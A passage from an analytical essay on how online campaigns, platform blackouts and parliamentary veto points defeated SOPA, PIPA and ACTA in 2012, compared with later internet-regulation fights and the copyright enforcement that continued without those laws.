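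Wyden also put a hold on PIPA on May 26, 2011, the day the committee approved it. Senators Jerry Moran, Maria Cantwell and Rand Paul later joined him, so the group had two senators from each party. Harry Reid did not file the motion to overcome their opposition until December 17, with a vote due on January 24. Without these holds, the Senate might well have passed a bill while its opponents were still a few dozen websites and campaign groups. Veto points helped defeat the bills partly by giving public attention time to grow.

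New kinds of opponent kept joining through 2011. In June, Union Square Ventures, an investment firm, organised a letter from venture capitalists who said PIPA would endanger new companies. In mid-November, three weeks after Smith introduced SOPA, law professors, internet companies and human rights groups all sent letters to Congress. On November 16, the day of the House committee's hearing, campaigners held American Censorship Day, when websites covered their logos or pages and urged visitors to contact Congress. Tumblr, a blogging service, connected its users to their representatives. The Business Software Alliance, whose members lose money to piracy, withdrew its support for SOPA on November 21.

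On December 21 the House Judiciary Committee published a long list of companies that supported SOPA, hoping to show that the bill was good for business. Opponents used it to choose targets. The next day a user of Reddit, a discussion site, announced a plan to move 51 domain names away from Go Daddy, a large domain name registrar on the list, and suggested that others do the same on an agreed date. Go Daddy dropped its support on December 23. By the agreed date, December 29, the pressure had eased so much that the company gained more domain names that day than it lost. Video-game players then put similar pressure on game companies and their trade association. Switching registrars took each customer little effort, and Olson expected even members of large groups to act in such cases.

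### The blackout

Reddit's administrators announced on January 10, 2012, that the site would shut down for a day on January 18. At about the same time, Leahy offered to have the government study the effects of blocking sites through the domain name system before anyone applied that part of PIPA. The offer did not satisfy opponents, who thought the provision could easily return.

On January 14 the White House answered petitions with more than 50,000 signatures against the bills. Three officials wrote that the administration wanted new legal tools against foreign piracy but would not support a bill that "reduces freedom of expression, increases cybersecurity risk" or undermines the internet. One of them was the president's cybersecurity coordinator, and the wording suggests that the engineers' objection had reached the administration. The statement came four days before the blackout, so the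 bills were already losing support at the top of government.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors debated whether to join the protest, and some 2,000 people took part in the decision. On January 18 the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a warning that Congress was considering a law that "could fatally damage the free and open Internet". More than eight million visitors used the site to look up their representatives. Thousands of other sites joined the shutdown. Google kept its search engine running but linked from its home page to a petition that collected more than 4.5 million signatures.

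ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had been keeping a public count of where members of Congress stood on the bills. It listed 80 supporters and 31 opponents on January 18, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents the next day. Reid and Smith postponed both bills on January 20, but the idea of site blocking returned in bills in 2025 and 2026.

Supporters fell by 15 while opponents rose by 70, so even if every lost supporter became an opponent, at least 55 of the added opponents had taken no public position the day before. The protest mainly moved uncommitted members to oppose the bills. Those members mattered because the bills' sponsors had never lined up a majority in public. ProPublica's *PROTECT IP Act of 2011* lists 41 cosponsors for PIPA. Even with Leahy added, that was 18 short of the 60 votes Reid needed to end debate. Many senators who had not sponsored the bill might have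 voted for it, but voters could now punish them for doing so.

### Mapping the debate

Benkler and colleagues wanted to know where the opposition's arguments came from and how they spread. They used Media Cloud, a program that collects stories from news sites and blogs, to search for the bills' names and acronyms. They removed irrelevant pages from the first results by hand, including Spanish articles about soup (*sopa*) and pages about the *pipa*, a Chinese instrument. The program then followed the links in each relevant story to find others, and repeated this until it found nothing new. This produced 9,757 stories published from September 2010 to January 2012.

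The researchers mapped these stories by week and month. Each dot is a media outlet or other website, and each line is a link from one to another. The more links a site received in that period, the larger its dot. The researchers treated a link as a sign that a writer thought a page worth citing, whether or not the writer agreed with it. They also read the prominent stories and talked to participants.

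The maps showed the campaign growing in three stages. For more than a year, a small group of technology sites, campaigners and bloggers kept the issue alive. From mid-November 2011, larger organizations joined them, including Reddit, Wikipedia, Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Millions of individuals took part in the week of January 18, and about a third of all the stories appeared that week.

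Specialist sites received the most links throughout. Techdirt received 337 over the whole period and the Electronic Frontier Foundation 315, while *The New York Times* received 78. Well-known sites also passed on the work of obscure ones. Few sites linked directly to Sanchez's criticism of the $58 billion figure, but Techdirt wrote about it and Reddit users sent readers to Techdirt. The researchers called this an "attention backbone". By their account, the bills' opponents changed the subject from piracy and jobs to censorship, and the film and music industries gained little ground in the online debate.

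Links show which pages other writers noticed, but they are a poor measure of how many people read them. The study did not cover Facebook, Twitter or email. Its most important omission was private lobbying, including meetings and telephone calls, which the study acknowledges might have mattered more than anything it mapped. This omission also weakens the finding about the film and music industries, because a coalition that relies on private access to legislators will look weak in a map of public web pages even when it is winning.

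Benkler and his co-authors cautioned that their findings might not apply to other campaigns. They had studied one dispute, about technology, which interested people who were good at using technology to campaign. The opponents only had to stop a particular bill, in a system with many points at which a bill can be stopped, and passing a law would have been harder. The study's optimism about online democracy therefore rests on what they called "the most favorable conditions", and by 2022 Benkler doubted that such a campaign would happen again.

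### Lobbyists or the public

Some people soon said Google and Facebook had won by learning to lobby Washington better than Hollywood did. Others said ordinary internet users had beaten the lobbyists.

Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* gives the evidence for the first version. Google spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2011, while the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which represents the big film studios, spent $1.3 million. At the end of the year the internet industry had 246 lobbyists and the big media companies had 241. Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation, which tracks money in politics, concluded that the David and Goliath story was "mostly a myth".

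These figures show that opponents of the bills had money, but they are a poor measure of who won. They cover spending on every issue, including Google's other business in Washington. They compare one company with one trade association, leaving out the record labels and the Chamber of Commerce. The spending totals also end in September, before Smith introduced SOPA. If the nearly equal numbers of lobbyists suggest anything, it is a stalemate, which fits the bills' slow progress in 2011 better than their collapse in January 2012.

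Campaign donations do not settle the question either. A December 2011 Sunlight Foundation review of donations highlighted SOPA cosponsors' ties to older media companies. That fits the belief that Hollywood had bought support, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. If donations had secured firm commitments, support for the bills should have held up better under pressure.

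The timing suggests that the public campaign was the immediate cause of the defeat. Opponents gained 70 members of Congress in a day, and it is hard to see how lobbying that day could have caused this. Fortune, though sceptical of the popular account, also named public anger as the immediate cause. Engineers, bloggers and small groups on the left and right had set out the campaign's main arguments a year before Google took a prominent part, so the technology companies did not create it.

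But the public campaign needed platforms to become a mass one. Before November 2011 most people had probably never heard of the bills, and Google, Reddit and Wikipedia could reach more people in a day than the campaign groups had reached in a year. Google had commercial reasons to help, as we would expect from Wilson's scheme for an organised interest facing new costs. Wikipedia is a non-profit whose editors made the decision in public, so its part in the protest is hard to explain as corporate lobbying. Lobbyists may also have given uncommitted members reasons to doubt the bills, which those members were glad to act on once voters began to call. The count of supporters and opponents cannot rule this out.

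The subtitle of political scientist Susan Sell's 2013 article *Revenge of the "Nerds"* describes the same events as collective action against "intellectual property maximalism". Collective action describes the alliance better than either rival account does, since companies, campaign groups and individual users all took part for different reasons. The alliance included both commercial platforms with something to lose and a public that already had its own reasons to object. Both matter for predicting the next fight, because the bills would have had a much better chance if either had been missing.

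### Did the platforms mislead their users?

Rights holders complained that the platforms had alarmed people with a distorted account of the bills. The MPAA had already published a blog post sarcastically titled "How to Generate Huge Petition Numbers" in May 2011. The MPAA's chairman, former senator Chris Dodd, called the January shutdown "an abuse of power". The complaint had some merit, because people go to Wikipedia for neutral information, and on January 18 it gave them one side of an argument and a form for contacting Congress.

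The text of the bills partly supports the complaint. By then Smith's rewrite had taken American websites out of SOPA and removed the requirement to block domain names. PIPA still allowed private lawsuits against American sites, but only those with hardly any use besides infringement, and Wikipedia could not fit that description. Readers who believed that either bill was about to close Wikipedia were mistaken.

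The protesters had reasonable replies. The House committee had not finished the rewrite, so members could still restore the old language. PIPA still contained its blocking provision, and Leahy had offered only to have it studied. Wikipedia also had reason to worry about SOPA's duties for search engines, because the bill defined a search engine loosely, as a service that categorises or indexes information elsewhere on the internet and returns links in answer to a user's query. A court might not have applied that definition to an encyclopaedia full of outside links, but Wikipedia's editors could not be sure.

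Supporters of the bills had also made claims stronger than their evidence. Newspapers had repeated the $58 billion figure for more than a year, even in articles critical of SOPA, before Sanchez's rebuttal reached a wide audience. The platforms' advantage was that they could put their claims in front of millions of people on a day of their choosing, less than a week before the Senate was due to vote.

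## How ACTA was defeated

The European Union and 22 of its member states signed ACTA in Tokyo on January 26, 2012, eight days after the American blackout. Ratification looked certain because the European Commission, which had negotiated for the EU, wanted it quickly, business associations supported it, and the European Parliament had welcomed the finished text in a resolution of November 2010. On July 4, 2012, with no election in between, Parliament rejected the same text.

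Street protests turned opinion against ACTA that winter. They were powerful in large part because the negotiators had chosen years earlier to work outside the established international bodies and to keep their drafts secret.

### Leaving the established bodies

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) already dealt with intellectual property. The WTO oversees the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which sets minimum standards of protection for its members. WIPO, a United Nations agency, administers the main copyright and patent treaties. Rich countries raised enforcement at the WTO first. The EU submitted papers on it to the council that supervises TRIPS in 2005 and 2006, and in November 2006 it tried again jointly with Japan, Switzerland and the United States. *The Changing Dynamics of the Global Intellectual Property Legal Order* (Subramanian, 2014)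 follows these attempts through the council's minutes and the trade press, which reported little support from other members.

WIPO was moving in the opposite direction. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil proposed that it pay more attention to the needs of poorer countries, and in 2007 its members agreed on a reform programme. According to *What's (still) wrong with ACTA*, a critique by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, the programme included promises of more transparency and easier access for non-governmental organisations, and recognition that intellectual property has to be balanced against interests such as human rights and competition. Under one item, members were to approach enforcement "in the context of broader societal interests". On October 23, 2007, three weeks after that year's WIPO assembly closed, the United States and the European Commission announced that they would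 seek a separate treaty.

Scholars call this forum shifting, which means moving a negotiation to a setting whose members or rules suit one side better. The Commission explained in 2008 that the membership and priorities of existing organisations did not favour such a project, and that a free-standing agreement gave interested countries more flexibility.

Negotiating outside the WTO and WIPO left out China, India and Brazil, which could have resisted strong rules in either body, and Russia, which did not join the WTO until August 2012. The negotiating parties could then agree among themselves and recruit others afterwards. The final text let any WTO member outside the talks apply to join, on terms set by a committee of existing parties deciding by consensus. Few governments like joining under rules they had no part in writing, as America's allies have since made clear over its chip export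 controls. Critics called ACTA's approach policy laundering, because officials could promote a standard abroad and then present it at home as an international obligation.

Supporters reasonably replied that TRIPS sets only minimum standards, so states are free to agree on higher ones, and that nobody was obliging India or Brazil to join. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thought the aim of harmonising enforcement among a wider group of countries "commendable in itself" and ACTA's failure disappointing. But his paper *The anti-counterfeiting trade agreement* (Floridi, 2015) set out five kinds of objection, starting with the secret negotiations and the lack of consultation.

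But Subramanian notes that no other WTO member expressed interest in signing. In May 2010, an Indian newspaper reported that India's government planned a common front against the treaty, and a month later the head of WIPO described ACTA as a sign of weakness in the multilateral system.

ACTA would have had no authority over its main target. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and China, the largest source of the counterfeit goods that European and American customs officers seize, was not going to join. A factory in Guangdong would have remained answerable only to Chinese authorities. The parties could stop its exports at their own borders, but TRIPS already required them to have procedures for that, so ACTA would mostly have strengthened border controls they already had. Unlike SOPA, it had no provision for using payment firms to reach operators abroad.

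### What the finished treaty required

Most of the final text concerned ordinary enforcement. Each party had to let its courts order infringers to stop and order counterfeit goods destroyed. In setting damages, judges could consider any legitimate measure of value the rights holder proposed, including the suggested retail price. Critics said this would overstate the loss, and they had a point, since a person who pays two dollars for a copied film might never have paid twenty for the original.

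ACTA required countries to let customs officers hold suspect imports and exports, including small commercial consignments. Rules for goods passing through a country were optional. These transit rules mattered to campaigners for access to medicines, who feared that officers would seize legal generic drugs on their way to poorer countries.

The criminal section required penalties, including prison, for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy "on a commercial scale". Negotiators had narrowed this section since the April 2010 draft, which Farrand compares with the final text in *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union*. The draft included wilful copyright infringements with "no direct or indirect motivation of financial gain", so it could have covered someone who shared films for free. The final text referred instead to commercial activities carried out for direct or indirect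 economic advantage.

The negotiators cut the internet section further. Earlier drafts had proposed rules on when internet providers would be liable for their customers' infringements. One option protected providers from liability only if they had a policy against unauthorised copying. Opponents expected such policies to lead providers to disconnect households after repeated accusations. The final treaty contained no rules on provider liability. It required effective remedies against online infringement and legal protection for the digital locks that prevent copying, and it asked governments to encourage businesses to cooperate against piracy. It allowed but did not require governments to let their authorities order providers to identify subscribers. The Australian legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall, although a critic of the agreement, argued that it retreated from the strongest existing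 standards (Weatherall, *ACTA as a new kind of international IP lawmaking*).

These cuts supported the Commission's main defence, that ACTA would leave EU law unchanged. Karel De Gucht, the trade commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament in February 2011 that the treaty was binding but consistent with existing rules.

This defence had two problems. First, the EU had no common criminal law on intellectual property. A proposed directive on the subject was still pending in March 2010, when the Parliament complained that trade talks should not bypass the normal way of making such laws. Second, the treaty defined key terms so loosely that it could be consistent with current law on one reading and go beyond it on another. European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, objected that "commercial scale" and "economic advantage" lacked proper definitions, although they determined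 who could go to prison. A binding treaty would also have made it harder for the EU to relax its own rules later.

### The price of secrecy

The negotiators agreed to keep their drafts confidential. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the American documents in 2008, officials relied on the exemption for classified defence and foreign policy records. The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, also refused to release its papers. Legislatures in the negotiating countries did not know the details, according to Farrand, but some companies did. The United States showed documents to "cleared advisors", including IBM, Time Warner and the International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of copyright industries.

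The ACTA negotiations were confidential, but much of the material leaked. WikiLeaks published a statement of initial positions in May 2008, and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, released drafts in 2009 and 2010. The American Society of International Law reported at the time that confidentiality was already breaking down when the governments officially published a draft on April 21, 2010. They still did not disclose which government had asked for what.

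The negotiators said, correctly, that confidentiality is normal in trade talks. If a government publishes its opening demands, the public sees every later concession as a defeat. Putnam's account, in which publicity narrows the set of acceptable agreements, supports the negotiators. By the time the EU signed in 2012, the final text had been public for fourteen months, so nobody needed a leak to find out what ACTA contained.

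The usual defence of secrecy justifies keeping a draft from everyone, but some lobbyists had seen ACTA's. The damage to the treaty's legitimacy was clearest in the European Parliament. Crespy and Parks (2017) interviewed members, assistants and campaigners there for *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*. Digital rights groups and the Greens began working together against ACTA in early 2010. They campaigned for openness first and left the treaty's substance for later, so members who disagreed about piracy could vote together. In March 2010, a large majority backed a resolution demanding access to the documents.

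The negotiators did soften the treaty, but their secrecy also made these concessions hard to believe, so they got little credit for them. The first version that the Commission sent to the Parliament had many passages blacked out. Crespy and Parks found that when a second version arrived, inconsistencies made opponents suspect that someone had removed the passages most likely to cause trouble.

Secrecy was neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of defeat. SOPA and PIPA also failed, though Congress debated them in the open. And eight months after condemning ACTA's secrecy, the European Parliament adopted a resolution from the centre-right and conservative groups that called the agreement a step in the right direction. Secrecy hurt ACTA later, when large numbers of people were paying attention, because it gave them a complaint that required no knowledge of copyright law.

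### From Poland to the rest of Europe

That attention came first in Poland. Donald Tusk, the prime minister, had presented the treaty as a success of Poland's EU presidency. When his government confirmed in January 2012 that it would sign, opponents set up a Facebook page that drew 100,000 views in less than 48 hours. From January 21 attackers knocked several government websites offline. By January 25 some 15,000 people had marched in Kraków and 5,000 in Wrocław. Members of a left-libertarian party wore Guy Fawkes masks, the symbol of the hacker collective Anonymous, during a session of parliament.

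Farrand links the timing of the protests to the American blackout, since Europeans had found the same websites closed and a campaign against online censorship was fresh in their minds when they learned of ACTA. He and others attribute Poland's leading role to its history. In its last years, the communist government had used copyright to censor, and Crespy and Parks add that people in the region saw the internet as a space of freedom in contrast to that past. Farrand also quotes a protester who objected to the procedure as much as to copyright: "They promised debates – nothing. They promised openness – nothing."

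Poland signed anyway. On February 3 Tusk suspended ratification, admitting that consultation had been insufficient, and two weeks later he said Poland would not ratify at all. Slovenia's ambassador to Japan, who had signed for her country, publicly apologised for her "civic carelessness". Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia also halted ratification, and Germany, which had not yet signed, decided to wait for the European Parliament. On February 11 more than 25,000 people demonstrated in Germany and about 4,000 in Bulgaria, and others protested in France, Britain and Romania.

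The protests against ACTA drew modest crowds for the size of the countries, but they divided the governments that had negotiated the treaty together. Opponents in the European Parliament could now cite several of those governments in support.

### The vote

Kader Arif, a French Social Democrat, was the European Parliament's rapporteur for ACTA, the member who studies a proposal and recommends how to vote on it. He resigned on the day of the signing, saying he would not take part in a "masquerade" and accusing the right of trying to rush the treaty through before the public noticed. His successor, David Martin, concluded in April that the treaty's benefits were "far outweighed by the potential threats to civil liberties".

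The Commission had meanwhile announced on February 22 that it would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with fundamental rights. The referral was a sensible way to test the Commission's claim that the treaty changed nothing, but it would also have postponed the vote, perhaps until the protests had died down. The trade committee refused to wait. Greens/EFA (2012), the diary of the Green group in the Parliament, records that centre-right and conservative members lost a motion to postpone by 19 votes to 12 on June 21.

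The campaign group La Quadrature du Net built a tool that let people phone their representatives over the internet, and protests continued on June 9 with events in some 120 cities. All five committees that examined the treaty recommended rejecting it, though some did so narrowly.

| Body | Against ACTA | For ACTA | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Civil Liberties | 36 | 1 | 21 |
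| Industry | 31 | 25 | 0 |
| Legal Affairs | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| International Trade | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Full Parliament, July 4 | 478 | 39 | 165 |

One member changing sides would have tied the vote in the Legal Affairs committee, and in the last days before the final vote Greens/EFA still called the result "impossible to predict". ACTA had more support than its 39 votes in favour, because many sympathisers abstained after the Parliament refused to wait for the Court. But even if all 165 abstainers had voted for ACTA, it would have lost by 478 to 204.

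The Commission withdrew its question to the Court in December 2012, so no judge decided whether ACTA infringed anyone's rights. Martin had objected that ACTA's vague wording might threaten civil liberties, and a ruling could have confirmed or removed that worry.

### Two gaps in authority

ACTA had two jurisdictional limits. It could not bind China, which had not agreed to it, and it could not bind the EU without the European Parliament's consent. When the Commission began formal negotiations in June 2008, members of the Parliament could object to the result but not block it. The Lisbon Treaty, in force from December 2009, made the Parliament's consent necessary for almost every trade agreement. In Putnam's terms, the people who had to approve the deal at home changed during the negotiations.

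Crespy and Parks argue that the Parliament wanted to show the other EU institutions that it would use its new power, since ACTA was the first treaty to come before it under the Lisbon rules. ACTA appears not to have been the first, as Subramanian points to a July 2010 vote approving a deal on sharing bank data and a December 2011 vote rejecting a fisheries agreement with Morocco. Their broader argument still holds, and the Morocco vote was also a warning to the Commission six weeks before it signed ACTA in Tokyo.

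The two limits called for different remedies. Admitting China and India to the talks would have extended the treaty's reach, probably with weaker rules, but would not by itself have satisfied the protesters in Kraków. Showing drafts to the Parliament from the start might have won European consent, but would have done nothing about factories in Guangdong. Negotiating in a small, private group kept the text strong at first but left the treaty with limited reach and vulnerable to rejection in Europe.

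### Why the others did not go ahead

ACTA could still have taken effect without the EU, but it needed six ratifications and got only one, from Japan in October 2012, despite protests in Tokyo the month before. The treaty still has no legal effect.

The obstacles differed by country. Mexico's Senate voted unanimously in 2010 to pull out of the talks, and in July 2012 it rejected the cabinet's decision to sign. Switzerland, which had helped negotiate the treaty, deferred its signature in May 2012 while Europe deliberated.

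The United States had tried to reduce the number of bodies that could reject ACTA. *Going It Alone* (Hathaway and Kapczynski, 2011) describes the government's plan to conclude it as a "sole executive agreement", which the president makes without a vote in Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who had put the hold on PIPA, disputed that this was constitutional. In March 2012 the State Department's legal adviser argued instead that Congress had approved the agreement in advance through a 2008 law on intellectual property. The plan still led to a dispute with Congress, and the United States has not ratified ACTA.

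The European vote probably discouraged other governments from ratifying ACTA. Much of a common standard's appeal comes from the size of the market that adopts it, and the EU was one of the largest. This is an inference from their incentives, though, and Japan ratified the agreement despite the vote.

### What four studies found

The business associations that backed ACTA had money and contacts. The groups opposing it were mostly poor and often badly organised, and most research predicts that such groups will struggle to influence talks between governments. To explain why ACTA failed anyway, Dür and Mateo interviewed 80 organisations on both sides in late 2012 and early 2013, in five countries and at the European and international levels. They concluded that a few citizen groups drew attention to the treaty, that this brought in more groups, and that the growing opposition persuaded decision-makers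 to drop it (Dür and Mateo, 2014). In their conference paper, *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, they add that business had to start campaigning in public, a strategy for which business groups are "ill-prepared", and did it badly.

This fits Olson's theory better than it may seem, since most people could take part by signing a petition or calling a free number.

Farrand compared ACTA with three EU copyright laws that passed. For one of them, which lengthened the protection of sound recordings, he found only thirteen stories in the British press. The Commission had copied a statement from the record industry's association word for word into a working paper on that law. For ACTA, he counted 25 stories on BBC News and in the *Guardian* and *Telegraph* up to December 2011, and 39 between January and July 2012. He calls this almost double, but the second count is only 56%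 higher than the first, while monthly coverage rose at least eightfold even if the first 25 stories were spread over only three years. A weakness of the count is that it covers British outlets, whereas the decisive protests began in Poland. Farrand concluded that the public had noticed one treaty and not copyright policy in general, so industry would continue to get its way when the public wasn't paying attention.

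Crespy and Parks doubt that attention alone is enough. In 2012 and 2013 they interviewed three members of the European Parliament, six assistants, eight activists and a party official. They argue that opposition in the EU succeeds when people inside the Parliament connect with people outside it. The protests changed minds in the Parliament because Greens, Social Democrats and digital rights groups had spent two years preparing to use them. Groups with a reputation for expertise approached receptive members of the centre right, while those with grassroots support worked on undecided Social Democrats and Liberals.

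Crespy and Parks support this with other cases. The Parliament rewrote a directive on services in 2006 after two years of mobilisation, and twice rejected a directive on ports. A campaign for greener public purchasing failed after relying too heavily on lobbying, and one on chemicals lacked both protest and enough allies inside the Parliament. Because these cases include failures, they are more useful than another account of ACTA's defeat would be. Mercea, who also studied the Stop ACTA protests, describes informal participants without organisational ties, whose style fitted uneasily with EU institutions. Crespy and Parks accept that the marchers were at first separate from the Brussels campaign, so the connection they emphasise was partly made later by the insiders.

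Subramanian's legal analysis draws on official minutes, court filings, leaked diplomatic cables and press reports. She argues that ACTA collapsed "from 'within'". The negotiators had arranged their forum to avoid opposition from developing countries, but the opposition that defeated ACTA came from citizens, academics and legislators in the negotiating countries. She says these opponents were united by a "network agenda" of privacy, data protection and free speech online, which she thinks cuts across the old conflict between rich and poor states. That agenda was clearly present in 2012, but one episode is weak evidence that it would last.

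All four accounts place the turning point in early 2012, when an obscure subject became a public one and a body with a veto had reason to listen. They differ over what mattered most in that change. None credits the excluded states with the defeat, and none describes the treaty's supporters as short of money or access.

Interviews are a poor way to settle that difference. Both sets took place after or close to the vote, when participants knew the result. Activists had reason to credit their own efforts, and members of the Parliament had reason to say they had listened to citizens rather than party leaders. Interviewing both sides, as Dür and Mateo did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

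Process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a chain of events and looks for evidence of each link, depends on getting the order of events right. Crespy and Parks place Arif's resignation weeks after the protests began and treat it as one of their effects. But he resigned within about a week of the first protests and a day after the big marches in Kraków and Wrocław, and his stated grievance was with manoeuvres inside the Parliament. Even a perfect chronology would show how ACTA was defeated without showing what would have happened if one link had been missing.

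The same European Parliament, elected in 2009, welcomed ACTA in November 2010 and rejected it in July 2012. The text had not changed, so neither a new majority nor a harsher treaty can explain the reversal. But the first vote was on a non-binding resolution and the second was a binding consent vote, so some members might have grown more cautious even without the protests. The American blackout, the marches, the governments' hesitation and the appointment of a new rapporteur also came within a few months of one another, so their separate effects can't be measured.

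## Internet enforcement in other countries and after 2012

SOPA and PIPA in the United States and ACTA in Europe all faced both public protest and opposition from internet companies, so their defeats in 2012 cannot show whether either was enough on its own. Campaigners in New Zealand, Russia, the United States and the European Union used similar methods in other fights over internet rules, and several lost. Copyright enforcement continued without SOPA, and in September 2026 members of Congress introduced two new bills to block foreign pirate sites.

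### Five similar campaigns

New Zealand's internet users held a blackout three years before the Americans did. A 2008 amendment to the country's Copyright Act, section 92A, required internet providers to adopt a policy for cutting off customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. It did not specify who would decide whether a customer had infringed. In the week before February 23, 2009, artists and other users replaced their online profile pictures with black squares, and on that day many websites went dark. More than 10,000 people signed a petition, in a country of about 4.3 million.

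Prime Minister John Key postponed the section the same day. In March the internet provider TelstraClear refused to accept the industry's code for applying it, and the government dropped the section. The retreat did Key little political harm, because the previous Labour government had written the section. His own government then drafted a replacement, which passed in April 2011 by 111 votes to 11. Under the new law, a customer accused by rights holders could receive up to three notices, after which a tribunal could order them to pay up to NZ$15,000. A power to suspend accounts stayed in the act but needed a further government decision to take effect. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber, and its courts cannot strike down acts of parliament, so opponents could not block the law once both main parties agreed on a text. They had won a fairer procedure and delayed the law by two years.

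Russian Wikipedia closed for a day on July 10, 2012, to protest a bill that would let officials blacklist websites without a court order. The bill's stated purpose was to protect children from sexual abuse images and from material about drugs and suicide. Yandex, the country's main search engine, crossed out the word "everything" in its slogan, and the social network VKontakte also objected. The lower house approved the bill the next day and the upper house a week later, and President Vladimir Putin signed it before the end of the month. Legislators narrowed the wording slightly, possibly in response to the protest. In 2013 a second law extended blocking to pirated films, and an official petition with 100,000 signatures failed to reverse it.

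None of the Russian bill's three formal veto points was a real obstacle, because Putin's allies controlled both houses of parliament.

Platforms and their users usually opposed new internet rules, but in the American campaigns over net neutrality they wanted the government to impose them, and internet providers did not. Net neutrality is the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike, without charging websites for faster delivery. In May 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, proposed rules that could have allowed providers to sell faster delivery. On September 10 Netflix, Reddit and thousands of other sites protested by showing visitors the spinning icon of a slow connection. The FCC received nearly four million comments. President Obama called for strict rules in November, and the commission adopted them in February 2015 by three votes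 to two.

In 2017, after a presidential election had changed the majority on the commission, it proposed to repeal the rules. Amazon, Facebook and Google joined the protest on July 12, and the FCC received about 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of these were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and a single college student generated more than 7 million in favour of net neutrality. In a University of Maryland survey, which is better evidence of public opinion, 83 percent of people opposed repeal after reading arguments from both sides. The commissioners, who are not elected, repealed the rules anyway, again by three votes to two. The Senate voted to reverse the repeal in 2018, but the House never voted on it.

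The EU's Copyright Directive is the closest comparison to ACTA, because it too had to pass the European Parliament. Its most disputed article made large platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they had tried to license the works and block unlicensed ones. Critics expected the platforms to install automatic filters that would also remove parodies and other lawful posts.

Several editions of Wikipedia closed in protest in early July 2018, and on July 5 the Parliament refused, by 318 votes to 278, to open negotiations on its committee's text. But that September it approved an amended version. An online petition against the directive gathered about five million signatures, and on March 23, 2019, police counted some 40,000 marchers in Munich alone. Three days later the Parliament adopted the directive by 348 votes to 274. Just before that vote, members had refused by five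 votes to consider amendments that could have deleted the disputed article. Several later said they had pressed the wrong button, so the article may have survived because of voting errors.

| Campaign | Scale | Who could stop the measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2009 | Blackout; more than 10,000 signatures | One chamber, with a government free to drop its predecessor's law | Section dropped; softer law passed in 2011 |
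| Russia, 2012 | One-day closure of Wikipedia; protests by large internet firms | Two houses and a president, all aligned | Law passed within weeks |
| US net neutrality, 2014 | Thousands of websites; nearly 4 million comments | Three of five commissioners | Protesters got the rules they wanted |
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Largest platforms; 22 million comments, most of them fake | Three of five commissioners, under a new majority | Rules repealed |
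| EU Copyright Directive, 2018–19 | About 5 million signatures; large marches | European Parliament and member governments | Delayed, amended and passed |

The size of a protest does not predict these results well. The 2017 campaign had bigger companies behind it than the 2014 one, and the marches against the directive drew larger crowds than those against ACTA. It mattered more whether the people with a veto had reason to fear the protesters or to agree with them.

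Legislators' power to amend the text also mattered. The European Parliament could only accept or reject ACTA, but negotiators on the directive could answer some objections and keep the rest of the law. They exempted non-profit encyclopaedias, reduced the obligations on young companies and protected quotation and parody. Wikipedia's editors still protested, but on behalf of other sites. Newspapers had a reason to support the directive, because a separate article gave press publishers a right to charge online services for using their work. Axel Voss, who steered the directive through the Parliament, supported it, whereas ACTA's second rapporteur had recommended rejection. This difference fits Crespy and Parks' argument about allies inside the institution.

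Five campaigns are still a small sample, and all are famous. Histories of protest rarely include measures like Australia's 2015 site-blocking law, which passed with the support of both main parties and without a national blackout. Counting such measures would make enforcement look more successful than it does in the table.

### Enforcement without SOPA

On January 19, 2012, the day after the American blackout, the Justice Department announced charges against Megaupload, one of the world's largest file-sharing sites, and seized its domain names. Police in New Zealand arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, at the department's request. The American authorities could act under existing law because Megaupload used .com addresses and leased servers in Virginia. SOPA would have helped them only against sites without such ties. Customs agents also kept seizing domain names, and in one operation in late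 2013 they and their foreign partners seized 706.

Companies took on some of the remaining enforcement voluntarily. In June 2011, before SOPA was introduced, Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and other payment firms agreed on procedures for cutting off infringing sites. In July 2013 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other advertising networks accepted similar guidelines with the White House's encouragement. These agreements covered two of the four kinds of company that SOPA would have regulated, and they needed no vote in Congress. They did not require a judge's approval either, although SOPA's opponents had complained loudly about letting rights holders cut off a site's money with a letter.

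Voluntary agreements last only as long as the companies want them. In 2013 the largest American internet providers began sending warnings to customers whom rights holders accused of sharing files, under a plan the White House had helped arrange. The parties ended the plan in January 2017, and the film studios' association complained that it had failed to deter persistent infringers.

Outside the United States, courts ordered the blocking that Congress had declined to require. Britain's High Court relied on a section of copyright law that implemented a 2001 EU directive, so the government did not need a new blocking bill that could draw protests. A judge ordered BT, the largest provider, to block the site Newzbin2 in 2011, and an order against The Pirate Bay followed in 2012. Hughes (2024), in *Comparative Online Bad Guys*, found that courts in dozens of jurisdictions hear such cases. In *Rep.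 Lofgren Introduces Targeted Legislation to Combat Foreign Online Piracy*, the office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said more than 40 countries had blocking laws, while the Motion Picture Association claimed more than 55 in the same press release.

Rights holders also won similar orders in the United States, often against defendants who never appeared in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) acknowledged that studios often obtained blocking orders without a new law. In November 2026, the satellite broadcaster DISH asked a New York court for an especially broad order against a pirate television service whose alleged operators live in Morocco and Tunisia. According to TorrentFreak (2026), a news site about copyright and file sharing, the proposed order named web hosts and domain registrars as well as WhatsApp and Gmail, which the service used to talk to customers.

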